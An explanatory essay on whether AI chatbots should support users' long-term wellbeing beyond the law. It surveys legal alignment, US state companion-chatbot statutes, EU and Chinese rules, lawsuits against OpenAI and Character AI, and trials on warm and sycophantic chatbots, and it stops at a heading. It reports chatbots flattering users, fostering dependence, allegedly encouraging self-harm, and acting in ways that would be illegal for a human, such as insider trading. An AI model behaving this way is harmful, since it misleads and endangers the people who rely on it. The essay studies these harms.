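# Whether AI systems should support users' long-term health and wellbeing beyond what the law requires

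## What it means for an AI system to go beyond the law for its users

Companies that offer chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have to obey the law. Whether the chatbots should also serve their users' long-term health and wellbeing is a separate question. Wellbeing here means how well a person's life goes for them, including their health, though theories differ on what it consists of.

Suppose a forty-year-old man who lives alone talks to a chatbot for two hours every night about being lonely. The chatbot answers at once and is never short with him. He knows it is software. He is in no danger, nobody is defrauding him, the company has made every disclosure the law requires, and he says truthfully that he feels better when he logs off. The conversations are lawful whether a year of them leaves him steadier and readier to see people or leaves him with nobody to talk to except the chatbot.

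People do use chatbots in roughly this way. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) opens with a blogger who fell in love with an AI character without meaning to and wrote, "I chatted for hours without breaks." It also cites a 2023 figure that users of Character AI, a platform for AI companions, spent on average four times longer in conversations there than people spent with ChatGPT. Some users in online forums credit their companions with easing loneliness, while others describe a dependence that looks like a bad human relationship. The man could be either kind of user.

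### Alignment, specifications and approval

Alignment is the work of deciding how an AI system should behave and making it behave that way. A company can go wrong by choosing bad behavior for the system, or by choosing good behavior and failing to produce it.

Many developers describe how they want their models to behave in a document called a specification. Anthropic calls its own a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents that document as a target for behavior, usually set between the present and three months ahead, and not as a claim that the models already behave that way. So a line about wellbeing in a specification is evidence of what a company intends, but showing how its chatbot behaves takes separate evidence.

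A chat assistant starts out as a model that has learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model produces two or more answers to the same message, a person picks the better one, and training makes answers like it more likely. Developers also use other AI models to grade answers against the written specification. An approval signal is a user's or rater's immediate judgment of an answer, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. Approval signals work well when a person can tell right away whether an answer was good, as with a clear explanation or a piece of working code. They work much less well for the lonely man, because a rater who reads one of his messages and two possible replies can tell which reply is kinder but can't see how a year of kind replies would affect him.

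In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call this narrow focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". They object to its assumption that what people prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them over time. Grading outputs against written principles doesn't solve the problem by itself, because this method still mostly looks at one output at a time.

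*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on training language models for wellbeing, gives the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous romantic signals. The chatbot keeps answering that the other person is probably just busy. This answer is comforting and may well be true, but repeated over weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation. A test that scores single answers will not penalize the repeated reassurance.

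### Law as a lower bound

One proposal is to use law to set at least part of how AI systems should behave. The survey *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) defines legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. A developer could train a system to follow the content of the law. The developer could also borrow the methods judges use to interpret texts, to give the system a principled way to read a vague instruction like "respect privacy", or borrow legal structures, such as the duties an agent owes to the person it acts for. Much of the appeal is legitimacy, because in a working democracy legislatures and courts make law in public and have to answer for it, whereas company staff write specifications for AI systems with little outside input.

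Legal alignment concerns how an AI system behaves, which makes it different from the regulation of AI companies. A statute that requires a company to publish its safety procedures, or to compensate people its product injures, binds the company and not its chatbot, because the law does not currently treat AI systems as legal persons that can hold duties. In one version of legal alignment, the developer builds the system to follow the rules that would bind a human in its place, whether or not those rules apply to software. An AI system that markets a product would then avoid fraudulent claims, as a human marketer must. Kolt and colleagues argue that legal alignment does not replace regulation, and that a developer or user can still be responsible for harm caused by a system that follows the law.

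Regulation might require the company to remind the man that he is talking to software, and legal alignment would stop the chatbot from deceiving him into buying a more expensive subscription. Even with both, he could still spend two hours a night talking to it.

What counts as going beyond the law depends on which human the chatbot is standing in for. A friend who listens every night has no general legal duty to get the user out of the house. A therapist has professional duties, and a fiduciary has a legal duty to act in another person's best interests, not for personal gain. Researchers have proposed building AI systems around a fiduciary duty of loyalty to the user, which Kolt and colleagues count as a possible form of legal alignment. If a developer did this, much of the wellbeing goal would come from a legal concept even though no law made the chatbot a fiduciary, so the line between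 following the law and going beyond it would be less clear.

Kolt and colleagues take up the limits of law when they ask whether legal rules are too lenient or too strict to serve as a target. On the lenient side, law often has no answer to questions that matter a great deal, and it encodes only a small part of what a community values. They conclude that legal alignment sets a lower bound: a system has to meet it to count as safe and ethical, but meeting it is not enough. Work that reaches further could pursue "more ambitious goals", and the example they pick is ensuring that AI systems support users' long-term health and wellbeing. For this they cite Kirk and colleagues. (The philosopher Iason Gabriel is an author of both papers.)

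That one sentence, hedged with "could", is about all they offer on the subject, and it doesn't argue that developers ought to adopt the goal. They then stress that even the lower bound, legal compliance, is not yet in place. Developers do not specifically design current systems to respect the law, and researchers have caught some systems doing things that would be illegal for a human, such as insider trading. A reader could fairly conclude that legal compliance should come first.

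"Lower bound" is also slightly inaccurate, because the right action can sometimes break the law. The survey says in the same passage that strict compliance can be unjust or harmful, and elsewhere gives the example of a self-driving car that will not break the speed limit in a health emergency.

The lack of a legal rule also does not mean that lawmakers looked at a practice and found it harmless. In the United States, free speech protections may prevent some restrictions on AI systems. The fact that the man's conversations are lawful is therefore weak evidence that they are good for him.

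Kirk and colleagues say much more about what the ambitious goal would involve, partly because they show why it is hard. They propose "socioaffective alignment", which concerns how an AI system behaves within the social and psychological relationship it forms with its user. Conventional methods assume that a user's goals exist before the conversation starts and don't change during it. This assumption fails in a long relationship. After six months, the man's wish for two hours of chat is partly a product of the chats, so a developer can't simply consult that wish to find out whether the chats serve him. What he wants tonight conflicts with what he would want for his life, and an approval signal records only what he wants tonight.

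### Three strengths of the goal

"Supporting users' long-term wellbeing" could mean at least three things, and they differ a lot in how much they demand.

*Not undermining wellbeing* is the least demanding. When the man types that he is going to bed, the chatbot wishes him good night and does not coax him into staying another half hour. When he complains about his sister, it does not agree that she never cared about him just to please him. Such unwarranted agreement or affirmation is called sycophancy. Anthropic's specification, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), similarly says that Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not try to foster excessive engagement or reliance where this isn't in the person's genuine interest. OpenAI describes a related commitment to optimize responses for the benefit of users and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

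*Supporting wellbeing on request* requires the user to ask. Suppose the man says he wants to have two people he could call by summer, and asks the chatbot to hold him to it. The chatbot helps him make a plan, asks on Thursday whether he rang his old colleague, and tells him when he seems to be making excuses. He can drop the plan whenever he likes.

*Promoting wellbeing unasked* goes furthest. The man has asked only for company, but one night the chatbot tells him that he hasn't mentioned seeing another person in two months, and suggests a walking group. Askell and Carlsmith describe a gentle form of this. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. In a much stronger form, the chatbot would end the session after one hour, whatever the man wanted.

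The boundary between not undermining wellbeing and promoting it is also blurry. A chatbot might be honest and never try to keep a user online, yet their conversations could still take up evenings he would otherwise have spent with people. It would then be making his life worse without behaving badly, and to stop, it might have to raise something he never asked about. Anyone who wants to go no further than "not undermining" has to decide whether that covers only harm from how the chatbot talks, or also harm from the hours it takes up. The narrower reading is easier to check, since a tester can look for coaxing in a transcript, and it is closer to an ordinary legal prohibition.

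Three groups of researchers called for goals of this kind in 2026, though the goals differ in strength. *Positive Alignment*, by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for AI systems that actively support human flourishing, in ways that users help to define, while remaining safe. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google Research and Google DeepMind, want alignment methods that "actively foster long-term human well-being", but leave open how far a system should go without being asked. Anderson and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and Purdue University, make the most limited request, which is that providers offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that they optimize and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. Several of these researchers work for companies that build chatbots, but their research papers do not commit the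 companies to anything.

### Why the weakest goal does not justify the strongest

The argument for not undermining users' wellbeing is that if a company builds a product that lonely people confide in, it shouldn't build the product to work against them. Someone can accept this and have no opinion about how those people should spend their evenings. Promoting their wellbeing unasked requires extra premises, and people who accept the first argument can easily disagree about those.

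Going beyond the law to support a user's wellbeing also assumes that the developer, or the chatbot, can identify what would be good for that user. Laukkonen and colleagues favor going well past harm prevention, yet they grant that harm prevention has clearer criteria for success, and that it is easier to specify what a model should not do than to define flourishing across many different lives. Few people would defend pressuring a lonely man to stay online, but it is much harder to say whether he would be happier in a walking group. He may have tried one, he may be stuck at home looking after a parent, or he may like his life well enough apart from the last two hours of the day. The chatbot has only his messages to go on. A friend could misjudge him too, but a chatbot's default can repeat that mistake with everyone whose messages look like his.

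Support beyond the law also varies in who decides what is good for the user. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help bring their actions into line with their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Asking the man on Thursday about a call he planned to make is consented guidance. If the system cut him off after an hour because a product team thought an hour was enough, that would be technocratic imposition. It would also be paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices, without consent, for that person's own good. A chatbot that simply doesn't coax him to keep talking doesn't interfere with his choices, so even people who dislike being nagged by software can want this kind of restraint.

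OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It worries that if it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. The same worry applies fairly naturally to OpenAI's view of what is good for one user.

Advocates of the more ambitious goals often compare AI systems to professionals. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that a physician's job includes promoting health as well as preventing disease, and that clients hire a lawyer for her judgment but make the final choice themselves. Anderson and colleagues add the therapist who doesn't accept every story a client tells, and the parent who doesn't give a child candy every time the child asks. The physician, the lawyer and the therapist make a good case for support on request, because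 people come to them for help, but the parent is a bad model for how a company should treat an adult customer.

The analogy with a physician gives some support to offering help the user hasn't asked for. A doctor seeing a patient about a sore knee may also mention smoking, and most people would consider that part of the job. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could mention the walking group once and drop the subject if the man isn't interested. The analogy doesn't support ending his session after an hour, because a doctor who brings up smoking isn't entitled to take away the patient's cigarettes.

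## What the law already requires

The legal minimum for a consumer chatbot depends on where the user lives, how old the user is and what the chatbot can do. In the United States, most rules written specifically for chatbots come from the states. Levy (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Congress has done little to regulate AI. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

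A company that wants to know the minimum the law requires has to check whether its product meets the definition in each state's chatbot statute and which of its users are children. Even if it complies with all of these statutes, it also has to assess its potential liability under older law on defective products, negligence and deception.

### The state companion chatbot laws

By September 1, 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which keep up a personal or emotional relationship with a user. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares these laws. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

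Most of these laws cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots that serve business purposes or some other narrow function, such as a limited feature in a video game. California's definition depends on whether a system "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", and the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. So a company can't avoid California's law just by not calling its product a companion.

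All twelve laws require providers to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI system. Some require this at the start of a conversation, and others require reminders during long ones. Washington's law goes furthest by requiring providers to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. Several other states require that only for minors.

All twelve also require a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and a provider usually may not offer the chatbot without one. The protocol must detect such statements and refer the user to crisis services. Several states extend the requirement to other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence to others. Oregon requires providers to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot does when someone keeps talking about suicide after receiving crisis resources.

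Several of the laws bar a chatbot from presenting itself as a mental health professional or as able to provide licensed care. At least eight other state laws, which cover only mental health chatbots, contain similar restrictions, and Colorado's companion law extends the restriction to dietitians and attorneys. These rules mostly restrict claims to hold a license, so a chatbot that makes no such claim can usually still discuss a user's marriage with them every evening.

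Ten of the twelve laws add duties to protect minors. Typically the provider must take "reasonable measures" against sexual content, emotional manipulation and tricks that maximize engagement, such as points and rewards, and must give parents some controls. Most of these duties apply only when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Connecticut's stricter law bars providers from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

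These requirements do very little for the lonely man who chats for two hours a night. Suppose he lives in California. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the state's newest chatbot statute, including the short amended section on operators' duties to every user. The operator must give notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". It must also maintain "a protocol for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", and publish the details. But the man already knows that he is talking to software, and he isn't suicidal, so the operator can meet both duties without changing how he spends his evenings.

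### California's SB 1119

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") on September 10, 2026. The state's earlier statute, SB 243, required operators to give known minors an AI disclosure and a break reminder every three hours, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. SB 1119 replaces those provisions with a much longer list of protections for minors. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties start on July 1. Read literally, the text deletes the old protections for minors six months before most of the replacements begin.

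Under the new law, an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong explain that app operators will mostly rely on an age signal from the device's operating system or the app store. Website operators will need to make a reasonable determination themselves, and under the state attorney general's proposed regulations, a user's own statement of age is not enough. An operator can also exclude children, and then it only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

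Operators that let children in must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must document what they did to reduce those risks. They also have to set defaults that only a parent can change:

- The chatbot does not carry memory over from earlier conversations, although users aged 16 and 17 may reopen a stored one.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts at most one hour, and total use at most two hours a day.

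These limits could also apply to the lonely man. If his operator chooses not to determine users' ages, the one-hour limit applies to him unless the operator actually knows he is not a child.

The statute also requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behavior toward children. Some are obvious, such as encouraging self-harm. Others concern the child's relationship with the chatbot, such as simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, or encouraging "reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". One clause covers "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", which presumably still allows a chatbot to praise a child's good essay.

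Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm from a breach of the main protections can also sue, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to "serious emotional distress". Operators must commission an independent child safety audit by January 1, 2029 and every two years after that, though those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

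### New York's S9051B

New York takes a blunter approach in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which prohibits twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which is broad enough to include general assistants. Customer service bots are exempt, and so are research and technical tools, as long as they can't respond on other topics.

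A few of the twelve features, such as promoting suicide or producing sexual material, have no serious defenders, but several others are ordinary chatbot behavior. An operator breaks the law if its product will, "at any point" in an interaction with a minor, "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". It also breaks the law if the outputs suggest that the chatbot has human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, or present something as the chatbot's own opinion. The chatbot may not ask about the user's feelings except in direct response to a prompt, or use health or personal information the user shared more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session.

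These laws require companies to provide some protections for children that were once largely voluntary. Anthropic chose to include avoiding sycophancy in Claude's specification, but with a minor in New York, avoiding it becomes a legal duty. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that states are moving beyond disclosures and crisis protocols to regulate how chatbots are designed and operated.

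Adults in New York can use these features only after the operator has checked their age. Until the attorney general's rules are in place, the operator may accept a user's stated age without checking it only when the user claims to be a minor.

### Whether these laws already go too far

Ambrose (2026) wrote *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. It came out in August, before either governor signed. Ambrose argues that many chatbot bills copy ideas that already failed for social media. The mistakes Ambrose lists include age checks for all users, content restrictions, regulated time limits and what Ambrose calls scapegoating sycophancy. Ambrose says such rules cut children off from useful tools and at least inconvenience adults, without properly addressing the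 dangers.

Ambrose supports some regulation. The report cites recent child suicides as evidence of a clear need for effective rules, and it supports parental controls, safeguards for conversations about suicide, and an opt-in "child flag" that a parent sets once on a device.

Trade groups made narrower complaints about the New York bill. Writing for a computer industry association, Sepe (2026) argued in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* that the definitions were vague and subjective, and that the bill should cover children under 13 instead of everyone under 18. The Business Council (2026) said an earlier draft would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for rejecting a stricter California bill in 2025, according to the legislative analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*.

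The Future of Privacy Forum gives two examples of the problem, which the consultant Brinsa (2026) repeats in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. In the first, a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a candy bar that contains peanuts. New York's memory rule may bar the chatbot from using that information to warn the child. In the second, a child confides something and the chatbot says it is proud of the child for speaking up. That might be harmless encouragement, or it might count as the flattery that the law forbids.

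Supporters reply that children have already died. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the Assembly, said lawmakers must act to prevent more deaths like Adam Raine's. Raine was a 16-year-old who died by suicide after discussing it extensively with ChatGPT. His death is a strong reason to have a law, though it doesn't justify every clause of this bill.

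California's law holds up better against Ambrose's objection than New York's does. Its limits on time and memory are defaults that a parent can change, which is close to the parental controls Ambrose wants. Its definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe, so the peanut warning would be lawful there. The objection still has some force when no parent has linked an account, because then nobody can lift the limits. It is much stronger against New York's memory rule, which parents cannot waive and which has no safety exception.

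### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act protects adults as well as children. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques meet three demanding conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort someone's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation.

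A regulator doesn't have to show that the company meant to distort anyone's behavior, since the effect is enough. A chatbot that kept begging a lonely man not to log off might come close to breaking the law if it led him into serious harm, but one that he merely enjoyed talking to for two hours a night would not.

China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on human-like AI services that it published in December 2025. The draft would have barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction or induce dependence. Providers would also have had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and step in when a user showed signs of addiction. These duties covered adults too, so the draft addressed the man's situation more directly than any of the American statutes. The regulator and other agencies issued final interim measures in April 2026,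 which have been in force since July, so a provider in China has to check each duty against the final wording.

### What plaintiffs must prove

A company that complies with every chatbot statute can still face a lawsuit. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 cases by December 1. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and gave people information about how to harm themselves, and they blame its "sycophantic design", among other things.

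In October 2026, at least eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it has already built protections for children and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT.

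These claims require different kinds of proof, and the details vary by state.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Where the difficulty lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defective design (strict product liability) | The chatbot is a product, its design was defective, and the defect caused the injury | Whether a chatbot is a product at all |
| Failure to warn | The company did not adequately warn of a risk it knew or should have known about, and this caused the injury | Whether a warning would have changed anything |
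| Negligence | The company owed the user reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm | Causation, and what reasonable care means for a chatbot |
| Wrongful death | A wrongful act, such as negligence, caused the death | Causation, when a person had other troubles |
| Encouraging suicide | The company deliberately aided, advised or encouraged it | Showing that design choices were deliberate encouragement |
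| State consumer protection | The company used a deceptive or unfair business practice | Tying the practice to what the company said or did |

The parents of Adam Raine argue that ChatGPT's design was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The article adds that courts have typically treated software as a service, and that strict product liability may not apply to it. OpenAI makes that argument in the Raine case and also denies that its technology caused the death, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026).

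In an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character AI after her teenage son died by suicide. The court treated the chatbot as a product because her claims focused on specific design features, according to another article in the National Law Review. The parties later settled. If the San Francisco court agrees with OpenAI that its chatbot is a service rather than a product, the strict liability claims will probably fail, but the negligence claims could continue because negligence law also covers services.

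Causation is easier to show when the chatbot did something specific. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which parents whose daughter died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering her off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. In another case, lawyers for Zane Shamblin's family point to a four-hour exchange just before he died, in which they say ChatGPT repeatedly asked whether he was "ready" (McGuireWoods, 2025). The lonely man would have no comparable evidence to show a court.

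### Free speech limits

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to regulate speech and can also block lawsuits seeking damages for speech. Courts have often used it to dismiss claims against media and technology companies, including claims that speech led a minor to suicide. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* finds extensive precedent for this defense.

Character Technologies argued in *Garcia*, with little success, that its chatbot's output was speech. In May 2025 the judge was "not prepared to hold" that it was "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses that qualifier. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. The judge did let the company invoke its users' right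 to receive speech. The free speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* calls the court's analysis cursory. Because the case settled, no appeals court ruled on the question.

If courts treat chatbot output as protected speech, a requirement to disclose a plain fact, such as that the chatbot is software, will usually be easy to defend. New York's restrictions on opinions and flattery regulate speech based on its content, which courts view with far more suspicion. Aiming to protect children wouldn't automatically make those restrictions constitutional. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors.

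The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites in 2025. That ruling relied on states' power to keep pornography from minors, so it may not extend to chatbots, since most of their conversations aren't pornographic. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says New York's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns. A law against chatbots flattering adults would be even harder to defend.

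### What the law leaves uncovered

Most gaps in the American statutes concern adults. Once an adult has passed an age check, companies must provide a disclosure and a crisis protocol and, in several states, be honest about professional licenses. Beyond that, a company may generally build a chatbot that flatters users, simulates affection and suggests they stay a bit longer, unless it deceives them or causes an injury that a court will recognize. In September 2026, thirty-eight states had no companion chatbot law.

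The law also mostly doesn't cover harm that builds up slowly, even for children. SB 1119 counts psychological harm only if it is "severe and reasonably foreseeable", and the EU's ban requires significant harm. If the man lets one friendship lapse in March and another in June, no single message is to blame, and a court would struggle to separate the chatbot's effect from that of his job, health or temperament. A chatbot could also make a million people slightly lonelier without harming any one of them enough to justify a lawsuit.

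The law also doesn't cover poor advice that never leads to a serious injury. The licensing rules stop a chatbot from posing as a dietitian, but they don't require its dieting advice to be good.

The law also barely covers benefits that a chatbot fails to provide. Crisis referrals are the main help that operators must give everyone, and children in California will also get reminders of how long they have been online. None of the common duties that Tobey and colleagues describe would require a chatbot to help someone sleep better, learn a skill or find a friend. If the man asked for help finding two people he could call by summer, and the chatbot answered vaguely and changed the subject, he would have no legal complaint.

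## Whether lawful AI use leaves people better or worse off

Chatbot laws and lawsuits deal mostly with serious injury, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary, lawful use affects people. The ideal study would take several thousand people like the lonely man, give a random half of them a chatbot to talk to every evening, and follow everyone for years. Nobody has run such a study. The randomized trials so far have lasted from one conversation to six weeks, and one team followed a group of companion chatbot users for about a year.

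Most of the trials compare one chatbot, or one kind of conversation, with another. Such trials can show which design is better for people, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

Researchers often report results as an effect size (*d*), the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small. If scores follow a bell curve and a treatment raises everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations, about 58% of treated people score above the untreated average, compared with 50% without the treatment.

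### A month of daily conversations

The largest trial tested whether it is good for people to talk to a chatbot that tries to form a relationship with them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained a steering vector, which is a direction in the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Adding the vector made the model warmer, so that it joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. This let the researchers vary the warmth in small steps, and they settled on five versions.

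In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly decided whether each person discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later, for a total of 3,534 participants.

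In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first. They never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

Participants' attachment to the chatbot grew over the same month. Those who talked to a warm version rated their sadness when the conversations ended 6 points higher, and it rose faster from week to week. They were also more eager to seek out AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. At the end, participants could give up extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once.

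None of this had a detectable effect on mental health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into an emotional health score, and questionnaires on loneliness and social contact into a social health score. After a month, the warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The margin of error for the emotional health difference was −0.05 to 0.05, so even a small average difference in emotional health is unlikely.

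The topic made a little more difference. People who spent the month on emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations took the place of something better, rather than being harmful in themselves, because the policy group did better than people who had only one conversation, while the emotional group did about the same. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so this comparison is weaker than the others. The study also had no group that went without AI.

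The finding that worries the researchers most is that people can want a chatbot more while liking it less, which also happens in some addictions. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of this pattern, and estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show it. They call it "dependency formation", which seems too strong. The label depends on trends in people's ratings over four weeks, and the rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People often feel sad when something they enjoy is about to end. Still, participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on, and it would be a bad sign in a friendship if someone felt less understood as they grew more attached.

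Attachment peaked at about half the maximum dose of warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found they had been getting warmer. The typical 2025 model had about 30% of the maximum dose, not far from the level that produced the most attachment.

### Flattery and other people

A chatbot that agrees with everything a user says could affect how that user treats other people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common such agreement is. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong, keeping only posts where readers had blamed the poster. On average, the 11 AI models they tested affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

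They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. People who got affirmation felt about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict.

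In one of those two, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and told others that an AI system had. The affirmation swayed both groups about equally. This casts doubt on the disclosure rules in all twelve state companion chatbot laws, because knowing that a compliment comes from software doesn't seem to weaken its effect.

The comparison chatbot in these experiments actively disapproved of people, so its disapproval may explain part of the difference. The researchers didn't establish who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. They also measured people's intentions straight after one conversation and didn't check whether anyone apologized later.

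*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) improved on this design by adding a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking the user's side or opposing it. The paper reports five studies with 3,075 people. The longest randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those given a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal problems over three weeks.

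People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one (*d* = 0.20). The sycophantic group spent just as much time with others, but came closer to treating the chatbot as an equal alternative to friends and family for advice (*d* = 0.19). The researchers think easy affirmation raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. That narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. The researchers couldn't randomly assign how understood people felt, so this explanation is less certain than the drop itself.

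The sycophantic chatbot didn't make people feel less understood by others or less intellectually humble than the neutral one did. People felt better after talking to it than after talking to either of the other two chatbots, but over the three weeks its effect on their emotional wellbeing did not detectably differ from the others'. In another study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. That suggests some of the effect Cheng's team found came from their disapproving comparison chatbot, though the two teams asked somewhat different questions.

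The main text of the article gives no outcome figures for the group with no chatbot, so readers can't tell from it whether sycophantic AI leaves people worse off than no AI. The difference between 5.51 and 5.70 might mean that the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their friends, that the neutral one made them more satisfied, or both. The researchers also chose topics in which users were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

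In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. A company that trains its chatbot on such choices will make it more sycophantic.

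### Shifting preferences

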